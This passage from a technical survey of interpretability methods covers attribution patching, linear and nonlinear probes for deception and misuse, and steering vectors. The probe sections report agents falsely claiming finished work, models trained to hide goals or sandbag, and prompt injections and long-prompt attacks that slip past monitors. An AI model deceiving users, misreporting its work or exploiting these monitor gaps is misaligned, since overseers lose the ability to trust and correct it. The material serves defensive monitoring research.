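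AtP\* also addresses cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and these effects can have opposite signs. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10%, as −9.9, shrinks the estimated total to 0.1. AtP\* reduces this problem by repeating the backward pass with the gradient blocked through one layer at a time, then averaging the absolute values of the results. This disrupts the cancellation but takes one backward pass per layer.

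In tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching missed a small minority of the important components. Kramár and colleagues recommend using it as a filter and then measuring the highest-ranked components exactly. The exact measurements correct false alarms, but they don't catch important components whose estimates were too low to pass the filter. To limit that risk, Kramár and colleagues also swap random groups of the remaining components and use the results to calculate an upper bound on the largest effect the filter could have missed.

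### Curvature as a warning sign

Zhang and Wang looked for a way to tell which estimates to distrust without measuring the exact effects. Their reliability score is the size of the quadratic term in the Taylor expansion divided by the size of the first-order estimate:

reliability score = |dᵀHd| / (2·|estimate|)

Despite the score's name, a high value means the estimate is unreliable. A score near 0 means curvature barely changes the estimate, and a score of 1 means the quadratic term is as large as the estimate. In the softmax example, the score is about 6.

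H is the curvature of the final output with respect to the swapped activation, so it includes the effects of all later layers. A simpler approach would use only the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, the nonlinear step that turns its input into its output. Zhang and Wang found that this local curvature was 2 to 66 times smaller than the full curvature, and that the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the local curvature produced errors above 750%, far larger than the errors without any correction. They conclude that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the swap.

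This fits with the softmax failure, because the softmax comes after the keys and queries and so is part of the rest of the network for them. Zhang and Wang swapped the outputs of attention heads, which come after the head's own softmax. On Pythia-410M, their reimplementation of AtP\* lowered the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, while the full quadratic correction lowered it to 1.0%.

The error also depends strongly on what the researcher swaps. For attention heads, the median error was between 4% and 7%, depending on the model. For neurons, it was 33% to 35% when the swap came just before the activation function, but only 4% to 6% just after it. Swapping a large piece of the model usually involves a large step, and swapping the entire residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, gave median errors of 42% to 45%.

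*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found no significant correlation between attribution patching and activation patching for one model, π0.5 (r = 0.089). For changes to words about direction, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any type of change, but the measured effect was negative. The study concludes that the method's reliability depends on the model. These failures affected the overall results, so researchers did not need unusual inputs to find them.

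### Correcting the estimate

The obvious correction is to add the quadratic term, ½dᵀHd, to the estimate. H is too large to compute for every component, since an activation of a thousand numbers has a Hessian with a million entries, but the correction only requires the product Hd. One can get Hd by computing the gradient as usual, taking its dot product with d, and differentiating the result. Zhang and Wang call this the Hessian-vector-product correction, and it takes nearly three times as long as ordinary attribution patching.

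If the step is long, the correction can overshoot or fall short. The multi-step version divides the swap into K equal parts and computes a new gradient and a new quadratic term at the start of each part. The bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K², so five steps make it 25 times smaller. For the saturated softmax, the methods predict these changes in the attention weight:

| Method | Predicted change |
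|---|---|
| First-order estimate | −0.030 |
| One second-order step | −0.206 |
| Five second-order steps | −0.991 |
| Exact swap | −0.995 |

One second-order step recovers only a fifth of the effect because the curve has little slope or curvature at the start. With five steps, the method takes measurements on the steep part of the curve.

Integrated gradients work similarly but use only slopes, averaging the gradient at many points between the original activation and the swapped one. If only one component moves, this average multiplied by d approaches the exact effect as the number of points grows. However, each head needs its own set of backward passes. With ten points for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, this requires 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that each task would take about 25 days on one graphics processor, whereas a single second-order step took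 between 2.4 and 28.7 hours.

*Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a faster version that moves the whole input gradually from one text to the other and so handles all components at once. However, this mixes each component's effect with those of the others. It also gives every point on the path equal weight, even though a component's activation may change mostly in one short stretch. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, instead weight each gradient by how much the activation changes at that point. With this change, the circuits were at least as consistent across new samples of prompts, and often more so.

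*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses relevance patching, which keeps the single backward pass but changes how gradients pass through nonlinear functions. The model's output stays the same, and the altered gradients are meant to predict the effect of a swap better than the true gradients do.

### Where the corrections help

Zhang and Wang measured the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. They tested name identification, as in the example with Mary and John, and factual recall, such as completing "The Eiffel Tower is located in". For the factual prompts, they made the contrasting text by replacing one token with a random one.

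| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five steps | Integrated gradients (ten points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | too slow |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | too slow |

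Five steps removed more than 80% of the error on name identification in GPT-2 and Llama, so most of that error came from the linear approximation. In Pythia-410M, a single second-order step overshot badly, but five steps brought the error slightly below that of plain attribution patching.

The results for factual recall are harder to explain. If curvature along the path caused most of the error, following the path more closely should remove it. Yet on Gemma-2-2B, five second-order steps and integrated gradients both left an error of about 41%. This agreement suggests that both methods followed the path accurately and that the remaining error has another source, perhaps a mismatch between the swap that the gradients describe and the one measured exactly. On Pythia-410M's name task, increasing the number of points from 10 to 35 should have moved the error of integrated gradients towards zero,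 but the error rose from 17.3% to 18.5%. A very sharp bend between the sampled points could also produce this kind of plateau. Either way, the 53.2% error on factual recall in Llama is not good evidence of how much error the linear approximation causes.

### One missed attention head

Head L4H11 in GPT-2 (layer 4, head 11, counting from zero) detects repeated words. It helps with name identification because the name that appears twice is the wrong answer. Its true effect is 0.765, which makes it the 7th most important of the 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated its effect at 0.174 and ranked it 27th.

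Attribution patching's top 20 heads included 19 of the 20 with the largest true effects. The one it missed was L4H11, which detects the repeated name, so a researcher who kept only the top 20 would have discarded that head.

The reliability score for L4H11 was 1.32, far above Zhang and Wang's threshold of 0.3, so a researcher would have known to check that head. The quadratic correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the head's rank to 12th, back in the top 20, but the estimate was still only about half the true effect. Zhang and Wang attribute such underestimates to heads with large activations, where changing a name produces a large step.

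### Limits of the reliability score

On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of all components and caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large. These figures imply that about 16% of all estimates, and only about 3% of the unflagged ones, were that far off, so the score was much more reliable when it didn't flag a component than when it did. Its overall AUROC was 0.70, but this rose above 0.97 when Zhang and Wang excluded either the quarter of components with the smallest swaps or the quarter with the smallest true effects, so most of its mistakes involved components that hardly matter.

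A more serious weakness for rare behaviour is that the score uses curvature only at the starting point. For the earlier function x + 10·max(0, x − 3), the score at x = 0 is exactly 0, so it would not detect the sharp bend at x = 3 that a step to x = 4 crosses. When Zhang and Wang estimated the bound on the remaining error from three points along each path, the actual error exceeded this estimate in 18% of cases for GPT-2 and 5% for Gemma-2-2B.

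### Correction by a few exact measurements

A researcher can also measure a few exact effects and use the errors they reveal to correct the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors follow patterns that make this possible. In an example on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and the same components tended to be wrong in the same direction on new prompts. In two larger models, heads' errors on one half of the prompts correlated with their errors on the other half, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.81.

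For a single prompt, the method divides the neurons in a layer into eight groups by estimated effect and measures eight neurons from each group exactly. It uses the median error in this sample of 64 to correct the estimates for all unmeasured neurons. It then exactly measures another 192 neurons, those with the largest estimates. Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 neurons per layer, so these 256 measurements cover fewer than 2% of them.

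The method lowered the average error by 17% to 26% on three tasks, compared with using the same computing time only to check the largest estimates. It took one to three seconds per layer, while measuring every neuron exactly took 53 to 125 seconds. The absolute gains were small because the total error was already under 2% of the total effect.

The sample used to calculate the correction has to represent ordinary neurons. When Zhang and colleagues used the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the error almost doubled on two of the three tasks. The errors for those neurons were a poor guide to the errors for the rest.

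With many prompts for the same task, a researcher can learn a separate correction for each component. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements across 50 prompts and added each head's average error to its estimated average effect on 100 new prompts. On factual recall, this cut the error by 75% to 79% in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. But on name identification in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, because they had measured each head mainly on prompts where its estimated effect was large, and its errors on those prompts may have been unusual.

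### Does the error depend on the input?

Zhang and colleagues found that a few components account for most of the error. These components' errors recur across ordinary prompts, so a developer can discover them by testing common inputs. The hypothesis about rare cases predicts the opposite. But a correction learned from common prompts could be wrong for a component that behaves differently on an unusual one.

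Most of the prompt pairs that Kramár and colleagues tested differed in a single name or place, but they also tried one less typical pair, made of two unrelated passages of ordinary text. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective at finding the important components on this pair. This is mildly reassuring, but one pair is too little evidence to show how the method performs on rare inputs in general.

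Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, come closest to a breakdown by input. They calculated the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 separately for each prompt in the name-identification task. Even these exact effects varied greatly between similar prompts, so much of the disagreement between prompts is real variation in how the model works. The gradient-based estimates added further error. They did not sort the prompts by how common they were, so their results can't be used to tell whether the linear approximation is worse on rare ones.

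Wu and colleagues found that when GPT-2 chose between singular and plural verbs, the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no components in common. A researcher who tested only one group would miss the circuit for the other, even with exact swaps.

Wu and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with extreme results on single prompts. The usual test of a circuit divides the change in its output by the change in the full model's output, so the ideal score is 1. If the full model's output changes by only 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.05, the circuit scores 5, even though the two changes differ by just 0.04. Wu and colleagues found that many of the very poor scores arose this way. Someone searching for rare failures by looking for the worst scores could easily mistake these scores for signs of defects in the circuit.

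Averaging over prompts hides rare behaviour more than the linear approximation does. Kramár and colleagues found a few components that mattered for only one prompt, for example because they responded to a single name. If a component has an effect of 3 on one prompt in a thousand and no effect on the others, its average effect is 0.003, and exact patching will rank it as low as attribution patching does. To find such a component, a researcher has to look at prompts one by one. Attribution patching makes this practical because it needs only three passes per prompt, and the researcher can then check the most suspicious results with exact swaps.

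## Linear probes for deception and misuse

Attribution patching is useful for studying a few prompts closely, but a developer who serves a model to millions of people also needs to check every conversation as it happens, with very little extra compute. Linear probes can do this by predicting a property, such as deception, from the model's activations.

A probe may fail because of the straight boundary it draws between the two classes, its training examples, the way it combines the words of a long text, or its threshold for raising an alarm. Its failures don't come from steps that are too long, because a probe is a fitted linear model.

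### How researchers train a probe

A probe turns an activation a into a score:

score = w·a + b

Here w contains one weight for each coordinate of the activation, and b is a constant. The most common training method, logistic regression, converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. A simpler method sets w to the average activation of the positive examples minus the average activation of the negative ones. With either method, the monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

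A probe can use anything that differs between the two groups of examples it is trained on, so researchers try to make the groups differ only in the property they care about. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, adapted a design from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They gave Llama-3.1-8B each of 306 true facts twice, once with an instruction that called the assistant honest and once with one that called it deceptive. They cut the last five words of each fact, so that the sentence could still have ended truthfully or falsely, and trained the probe only on the activations for the remaining words. Because those words are the same in both versions, the probe has to use whatever the instruction changed inside the model, ideally an intention to deceive.

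Linear probes need little extra compute because they reuse activations the model already computes, adding only one dot product per token. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) estimates that its probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to run a language model as the classifier.

Probes also don't depend on what the model writes. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that this matters to Anthropic because models increasingly think without putting their reasoning into words, so monitors that read only text may catch fewer problems. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case. Two versions of a model both denied having a hidden goal, but only one was lying. The transcripts had the same structure, so the text gave a monitor almost no evidence of which one was lying.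 A nonlinear probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

### When a single direction is enough

A linear probe can separate all cases only if every positive case scores higher than every negative one along some direction w. Such a direction doesn't always exist. Let s be 1 if the model asserts a claim and −1 if it denies it, and let t be 1 if the model believes the claim and −1 if it doesn't. The model is lying when s and t differ.

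In (s, t) coordinates, the two kinds of lie are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the two kinds of honest answer are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both pairs average to (0, 0), so any linear score has the same average for lies as for honest answers and can't put both lies above both honest answers. The product s·t separates them, because it is −1 for every lie and 1 for every honest answer.

But the network may compute this product itself and store it as a new coordinate in a later layer, where a linear probe can read it. Bajwa and Poesio found some evidence of this. Probes for deception worked best at layer 12 of 32, while probes for sycophancy, in which the model agrees with a user's false claim, worked best at layer 19. Sycophancy depends on both the reply and the truth of the claim, and they suggest the model may need more layers to combine the two.

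Even if a good direction exists, training may not find it. Activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 coordinates, enough for a linear rule to fit any labels on about 4,000 typical examples. Many directions therefore fit a small training set perfectly, but only some of them will work on new data.

### Familiar lies and unfamiliar ones

Three of Bajwa and Poesio's five deception probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out facts from the same source as the training data, and the other two reached 0.996 and 0.948. On two new datasets combined, the best probe reached only 0.722.

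Most of the probes scored much higher on AI Liar than on Roleplaying, the other new dataset. In AI Liar, the instructions describe a situation that makes an answer either honest or deceptive, while the wording of the answer stays the same. This resembles the training data, and four of the five probes scored above 0.95. In Roleplaying, the model plays a character with a reason to lie, and the honest and deceptive answers differ in content. The best score there was 0.706. The probes may have learned to detect a deceptive setting more than a deceptive answer. Roleplaying supplies 742 of the 796 pooled examples, so the pooled score of 0.722 mostly reflects that dataset.

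Apollo's own probe had reached 0.964 on Roleplaying with a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, and Bajwa and Poesio think model size is the most plausible explanation for the gap. But size made a much smaller difference in the direct comparison they cite, where a probe for high-stakes conversations scored 0.887 on a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.916 on one with 70 billion. Other differences between the two studies may therefore explain part of the gap.

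Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, searched for one training set that works for every kind of deception. They trained probes on the open model Gemma 2 9B, using many different pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, and tested them on ten datasets. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the choice of layer and 2.5% for the choice of facts.

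The standard instruction pair gave an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single replacement raised this to 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset, from a set of probes that each targeted one type of deception, raised it to 0.797. This last figure is an upper bound, because Natarajan and colleagues chose each probe after seeing its test results. In further tests on synthetic data, where they knew the type of deception in advance, matched probes often beat the standard one. Developers can only match probes to types of deception that somebody has anticipated, so this approach offers little protection against rare, unexpected types.

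When Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested a linear probe on separate parts of the same dataset, it scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. A single direction was therefore enough to detect nearly every type of deception taken separately, but a direction learned from one type often didn't work for another. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight published linear probes and found that they differed mainly in their training data. One of the eight was trained on a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with yes and once with no.

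Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to solve the problem with much more varied data. They collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and half of the transcripts contain a statement that the model should know is false. They then tested the probes on a different task, detecting AI agents that secretly pursue a harmful goal while doing ordinary work. After each of the agent's actions, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and measured how much the probe's score differed between the answers "No" and "Yes".

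The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of agent tasks, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. Performance was still improving when Hollinsworth and colleagues ran out of training data. These results are much better than Bajwa and Poesio's on unfamiliar lies, but they come from larger models, different tests and more data.

In one experiment, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. When the instructions identified the user as a business customer, a probe caught 94% of the false denials at a false-positive rate of 2%. When the instructions identified the user as a free customer, it flagged only 2% of the same denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model, when talking to free customers, may in some sense not believe that it has the goal.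 If a dangerous goal is active only in rare situations, a probe applied while the model is questioned in ordinary ones may have nothing to detect, and more data may not remove this limit.

### What an AUROC of 0.979 leaves out

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies deception during everyday work. AI agents carried out tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, where obstacles such as a broken tool or conflicting instructions made it harder to succeed honestly. A language model then checked what each agent told the user against a log of its actions. One agent used up its query quota before deleting any emails, but reported that it had deleted all the ones the user wanted gone.

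Zhang and colleagues replayed these transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and trained linear probes on its activations, so the probes had no access to the internal state of the agent that wrote the report. The test data contained 37 runs with false claims and 295 without, all from Google's Gemini models. The probe for false claims reached an AUROC of 0.979. At a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate, it caught all 37 runs with false claims, but at 2% it caught only 21 (56.8%), and at 1% only 7 (18.9%).

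Suppose that a developer uses this probe on a million items, of which 100 are deceptive, and that the measured rates apply to each item:

| False-positive rate | Deceptive items caught | False alarms | False alarms per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 | about 10,000 | about 530 |
| 2% | 57 | about 20,000 | about 350 |
| 5% | 100 | about 50,000 | about 500 |

At the 2% setting, a reviewer would have to check about 350 false alarms for every deceptive item. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because it loses deceptive items faster than it removes false alarms.

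The real rates are harder to interpret, because Zhang and colleagues set the false-positive rate per turn but counted detections per run. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns, so a harmless run had many chances to set off an alarm. But if the AUROC compares whole runs, it is high enough that at most about 5% of harmless runs can have set off an alarm at the 2% setting.

For half the alarms to be correct while the probe catches 57 items, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 17,500. A test with 295 harmless runs can't establish a rate that low, because even if none of them set off an alarm, the true rate could be around 1%. To measure the rate, a developer needs tens of thousands of harmless examples, including the unusual ones that are most likely to score high. Nonlinear detectors need the same testing.

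Running several specialised probes together, as the results of Natarajan and colleagues might suggest, can also make each one less sensitive. Zhang and colleagues also trained probes for concealment and for evasive wording, and combined all three into a detector that fires if any of them does. With the overall false-alarm rate set at 2%, it caught 14 of 39 deceptive runs. Each probe probably needed a higher threshold to stay within that rate, because any of the three could raise a false alarm.

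A threshold that works today may also stop working when the developer updates the model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) tested old probes on updated models. The linear probe's false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine test settings. The rate for a small neural network trained on the same activations at least doubled in seven, although the network's AUROC changed by less than 0.01 in every setting. Resetting the threshold brought both probes' rates back to within a factor of two of the target in all nine settings. Distribution shift caused these failures, and the linear boundary contributed little.

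### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google has used probes to detect misuse in the public versions of its Gemini models. Tests by Kramár and colleagues informed the design. The researchers trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, which is hard because attackers' requests often resemble those from people defending a system.

Most of the probes for Gemini were trained on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. But users can give Gemini prompts of up to about a million tokens, such as the code of several software projects, and an attacker can place a harmful request inside such a prompt. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99% of these attacks.

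For example, suppose a probe flags a prompt when the average score of its tokens is above zero. A harmful request has 500 tokens that each score 10, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is 4.5, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.99, almost the same as the −1 for a harmless prompt.

An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one. A small neural network first transforms the activation of each token j into a vector y_j. The probe then computes

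score = Σ e^(q·y_j)·(v·y_j) / Σ e^(q·y_j)

where the sums run over all tokens. The vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and v determines what score it contributes. Training adjusts both, and a probe usually adds up several such scores, each with its own q and v.

The weights help, but in a long input the harmful request can still receive too small a share of the total. If each token of the request in the example gets 148 times the weight of an ordinary token (because q·y_j is higher by 5), the request receives 99% of the total weight in the short prompt but less than 8% in the long one, where the score falls to −0.16. The attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks.

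Kramár and colleagues therefore tried probes that look for the most suspicious passage. The design they selected computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest result. They also tested a simpler fix from earlier work, which keeps the linear probe but replaces its average with the peak of a moving average. Here are the error rates of some of the probes and of Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier:

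| Detector | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Linear, peak of moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
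| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe with a moving average still scores each token linearly, but it missed only 1.7% of the long attacks, so averaging over the whole prompt had caused most of the misses. However, this probe also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, because a detector that looks for peaks has more chances to raise a false alarm in a long text. The selected probe caught nearly as many long attacks with far fewer false alarms.

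The last column covers attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised as stories. The selected probe missed 42% of these, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a far more flexible classifier than any probe, still missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

A probe can be combined with a language model. The probe accepts prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and passes the rest to the language model. With about 8% of prompts going to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the pair made fewer errors than either did alone, although the margins of error were wide. But the language model can't catch a rare attack that scores below the lower threshold, because it never receives that prompt.

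### Probes that track the position in a conversation

Probes can also score well for the wrong reason. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read. Probes had reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 at detecting these, but Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that the usual test is too easy. Their classifier reached 0.91 to 0.98 using only seven numbers that described the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, without using the content or the model's activations.

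The harmless examples came from other moments in the same attacked conversations. Injections tended to arrive at predictable points and lengthen the text, so probes could have relied on timing or length to detect them. To test this, Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with the same moment in a conversation without the injection. Standard probes flagged a median of 80% of these harmless moments across six open models. They also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack.

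Kale and Vishwanath then added both kinds of harmless example to the training data and retrained the same linear classifier. Its false alarm rate fell from 59% to 17% on moments without an injection and from 95% to 11% on harmless notices. The retrained probe still caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. All of these tests used applications that the probes had seen in training.

In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but the retrained probe flagged only 58% of attacks written as plain text, down from 89% before retraining. Better data removed a shortcut but didn't make the probe reliable everywhere. The original failure affected most ordinary cases, so it doesn't support the hypothesis that linear tools fail mainly on rare inputs. The usual test didn't detect this failure because both the training and test data contained the shortcut.

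### Do nonlinear probes do better?

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, trained linear and nonlinear probes on the same data. Their nonlinear probes, called truncated polynomial classifiers, start from an ordinary linear probe and add terms for combinations of coordinates. With the quadratic term, the score is

score = b + w·a + aᵀWa, where aᵀWa = Σ W_ij·a_i·a_j

and the sum runs over all pairs of coordinates i and j. Each W_ij determines how much the product of two coordinates adds to the score. In the earlier example of lies, where s stands for what the model asserts and t for what it believes, a single product term, −s·t, is enough to separate lies from honest answers.

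For an activation with 5,000 coordinates, W has 25 million entries. Oldfield and colleagues reduce this number by writing the quadratic term as

aᵀWa = Σ λ_r·(u_r·a)²

with 64 vectors u_r, each with its own weight λ_r. This takes about 320,000 numbers. Higher-order terms have the same form, with the square replaced by a higher power. Training adds one term at a time and leaves the earlier ones fixed, so the operator can stop after any term. The classifier can also stop by itself once it is confident, and compute the higher terms only for difficult prompts. As with the Gemini pair, a prompt that the linear term gets confidently wrong never reaches the later terms.

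Replacing a linear probe with a fifth-order polynomial improved detection of harmful prompts only slightly. Oldfield and colleagues measured the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The polynomial raised it by 0.04 to 1.35 percentage points on four models, although the gain reached 10 points for some categories of harm. For Gemma 3 27B, the linear probe scored 97.8% on held-out training data and 88.0% on the separate test set, while the polynomial scored 98.3% and 88.9%. Both scores were more than nine points lower on the test set, a drop about ten times the polynomial's advantage there.

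Comparisons on deception are more varied:

| Test | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, Gemma 3 27B (F1) | 88.0% | 88.9% (fifth-order polynomial) |
| Four unfamiliar kinds of lie (AUROC) | 0.47 | 0.42 (quadratic) |
| Agent sabotage, Kimi K3 (AUROC) | 0.89 | 0.94 (small neural network), 0.98 (attention-based) |

The second row comes from *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026), which tested a linear and a quadratic probe on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. Both did worse than chance on average. On one dataset, in which models falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous, the linear probe scored 0.13 to 0.14, so it ranked most lies as more honest than the honest answers. Linear probes trained on half of each dataset and tested on the other half averaged 0.93, though they also had the advantage of reading the model's activations after it was asked whether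 its last answer was deceptive. Even so, the failure on unfamiliar lies is hard to blame on linearity, because the quadratic probe did no better.

The best evidence for nonlinear probes comes from Kimi K3, a large open model. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained all their probes on the same transcripts, and the linear probe and the small neural network read the same activations. The improvement from 0.89 with the linear probe to 0.94 with the network therefore probably comes from nonlinearity. The attention-based probe is a small transformer that combines information across many tokens and then across several layers, so some of its further gain may come from the extra input. On the other larger models, all types of probe scored within 0.05 of one another.

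*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) offers an explanation for why linear probes fail on new data even when a linear solution exists. A probe trained on the Roleplaying data reached an AUROC of 0.706 when tested on cases where a model conceals insider trading, while a linear probe trained on the insider-trading data itself reached 0.936.

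They then described the activations by their 100 principal components, the directions in which the training activations vary most. They searched for a small set of components that worked well on the insider-trading data, and retrained the probe on the Roleplaying data using only those. With 13 components, the AUROC rose to 0.929. The probe was still linear and its weights came only from the Roleplaying data, so the useful information was already available to the original probe, which had put too much weight on features specific to role-play.

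Test labels aren't available for choosing components when a monitor is deployed, so Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe each component and judge which ones would apply more generally. This raised the AUROC to 0.881 without any insider-trading data. For sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, the same method raised the AUROC only from 0.606 to 0.662, although the search using test labels had reached 0.832.

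In the worst case, no practical probe would work. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) considers a model whose harmful behaviour depends on a trigger that resembles a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the secret key. A neural network could represent such a trigger but could not learn it from a feasible number of examples. A nonlinear probe could therefore memorise its training set and still do no better than chance on new inputs. Nonlinear probes might still beat linear ones when the trigger is simpler.

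Most failures of probes in these studies come from training data, pooling or thresholds. However, the comparisons between linear and nonlinear probes mostly average over whole test sets. A nonlinear probe could match a linear one on average and still detect a rare kind of deception that the linear one misses. To test this, researchers would have to train both probes on the same data, hold out a rare kind of deception, and compare how many cases of it each probe detects at a very low false-positive rate.

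### Translating activations into text

A probe gives one number for a property that somebody chose in advance. A newer kind of tool turns activations into text, which could reveal a problem that nobody thought to train a probe for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such method from Anthropic. It uses two copies of the language model, one that learns to describe an activation in words and another that learns to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the method doesn't need labelled examples of deception.

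Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and other methods supported these findings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret.

In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that it had become more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. One reason was that Claude Mythos 5.2, a new Anthropic model, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A tool that translates activations into text could be one such monitor. It uses a language model instead of a linear rule, so it isn't restricted to a single direction. But because training minimises the average reconstruction error, its descriptions could still leave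 out features that matter on only a few inputs, such as the lethality feature in the Alignment Research Center's example.

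## Steering vectors: changing behaviour by adding a direction

A linear probe detects a property using a direction in a model's activations. If the model relies on that direction, adding a vector in that direction to the activations, called a steering vector, should change the model's behaviour. Researchers have used steering vectors to make models more honest, less sycophantic or more likely to refuse harmful requests without retraining them. Some also use them to make rare outputs common enough to measure.

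### Building a vector and choosing its strength

The most common recipe is contrastive activation addition. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, describe a version that uses multiple-choice questions. Each question has two possible answers, and one of them shows the behaviour of interest. The researcher runs the model on the question with each answer in turn and records the activation at the answer token in one chosen layer. The steering vector is the average difference over all N questions:

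v = (1/N)·Σ [a(question, answer with the behaviour) − a(question, answer without it)]

Whatever the two versions share, such as the topic of the question, cancels out of each difference. To steer the model on a new input, the researcher adds a multiple of v to the activation at the same layer and lets the later layers run as usual:

new activation = a + αv

The researcher chooses the strength α, and a negative value pushes against the behaviour. Because v is the gap between the average activations with and without the behaviour, α = 1 moves the average without it onto the average with it. Bajwa and Poesio rescaled directions found by other methods to cover the same gap at α = 1, so that they could compare the directions fairly.

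To measure the effect, Tan and colleagues take the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour and subtract the logit of the other answer. They compute this score with the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fit a straight line. The slope, which they call steerability, is positive if the vector works as intended and negative if it has the opposite effect.

### Two linear assumptions

Let f(α) be the score on one particular input when the researcher steers with strength α. For a small push,

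f(α) ≈ f(0) + α·(g·v)

where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the activation on that input. Using one vector at one strength for every input assumes that g·v is positive on all of them, so that a single direction suits every input. Expecting twice the push to have twice the effect assumes that α is small enough for the approximation to hold.

Either assumption can fail without the other. Suppose g·v is 2 on one input and −1 on another, and both responses are exactly proportional to α. Steering still moves the second response the wrong way at every strength. The average slope is 0.5, so a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the vector works.

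The remedies are different too. If the push is too large for the linear approximation, a smaller push helps. If g·v is negative, a smaller push only reduces the damage, and that input should be steered in another direction or not at all.

### Inputs that move the opposite way

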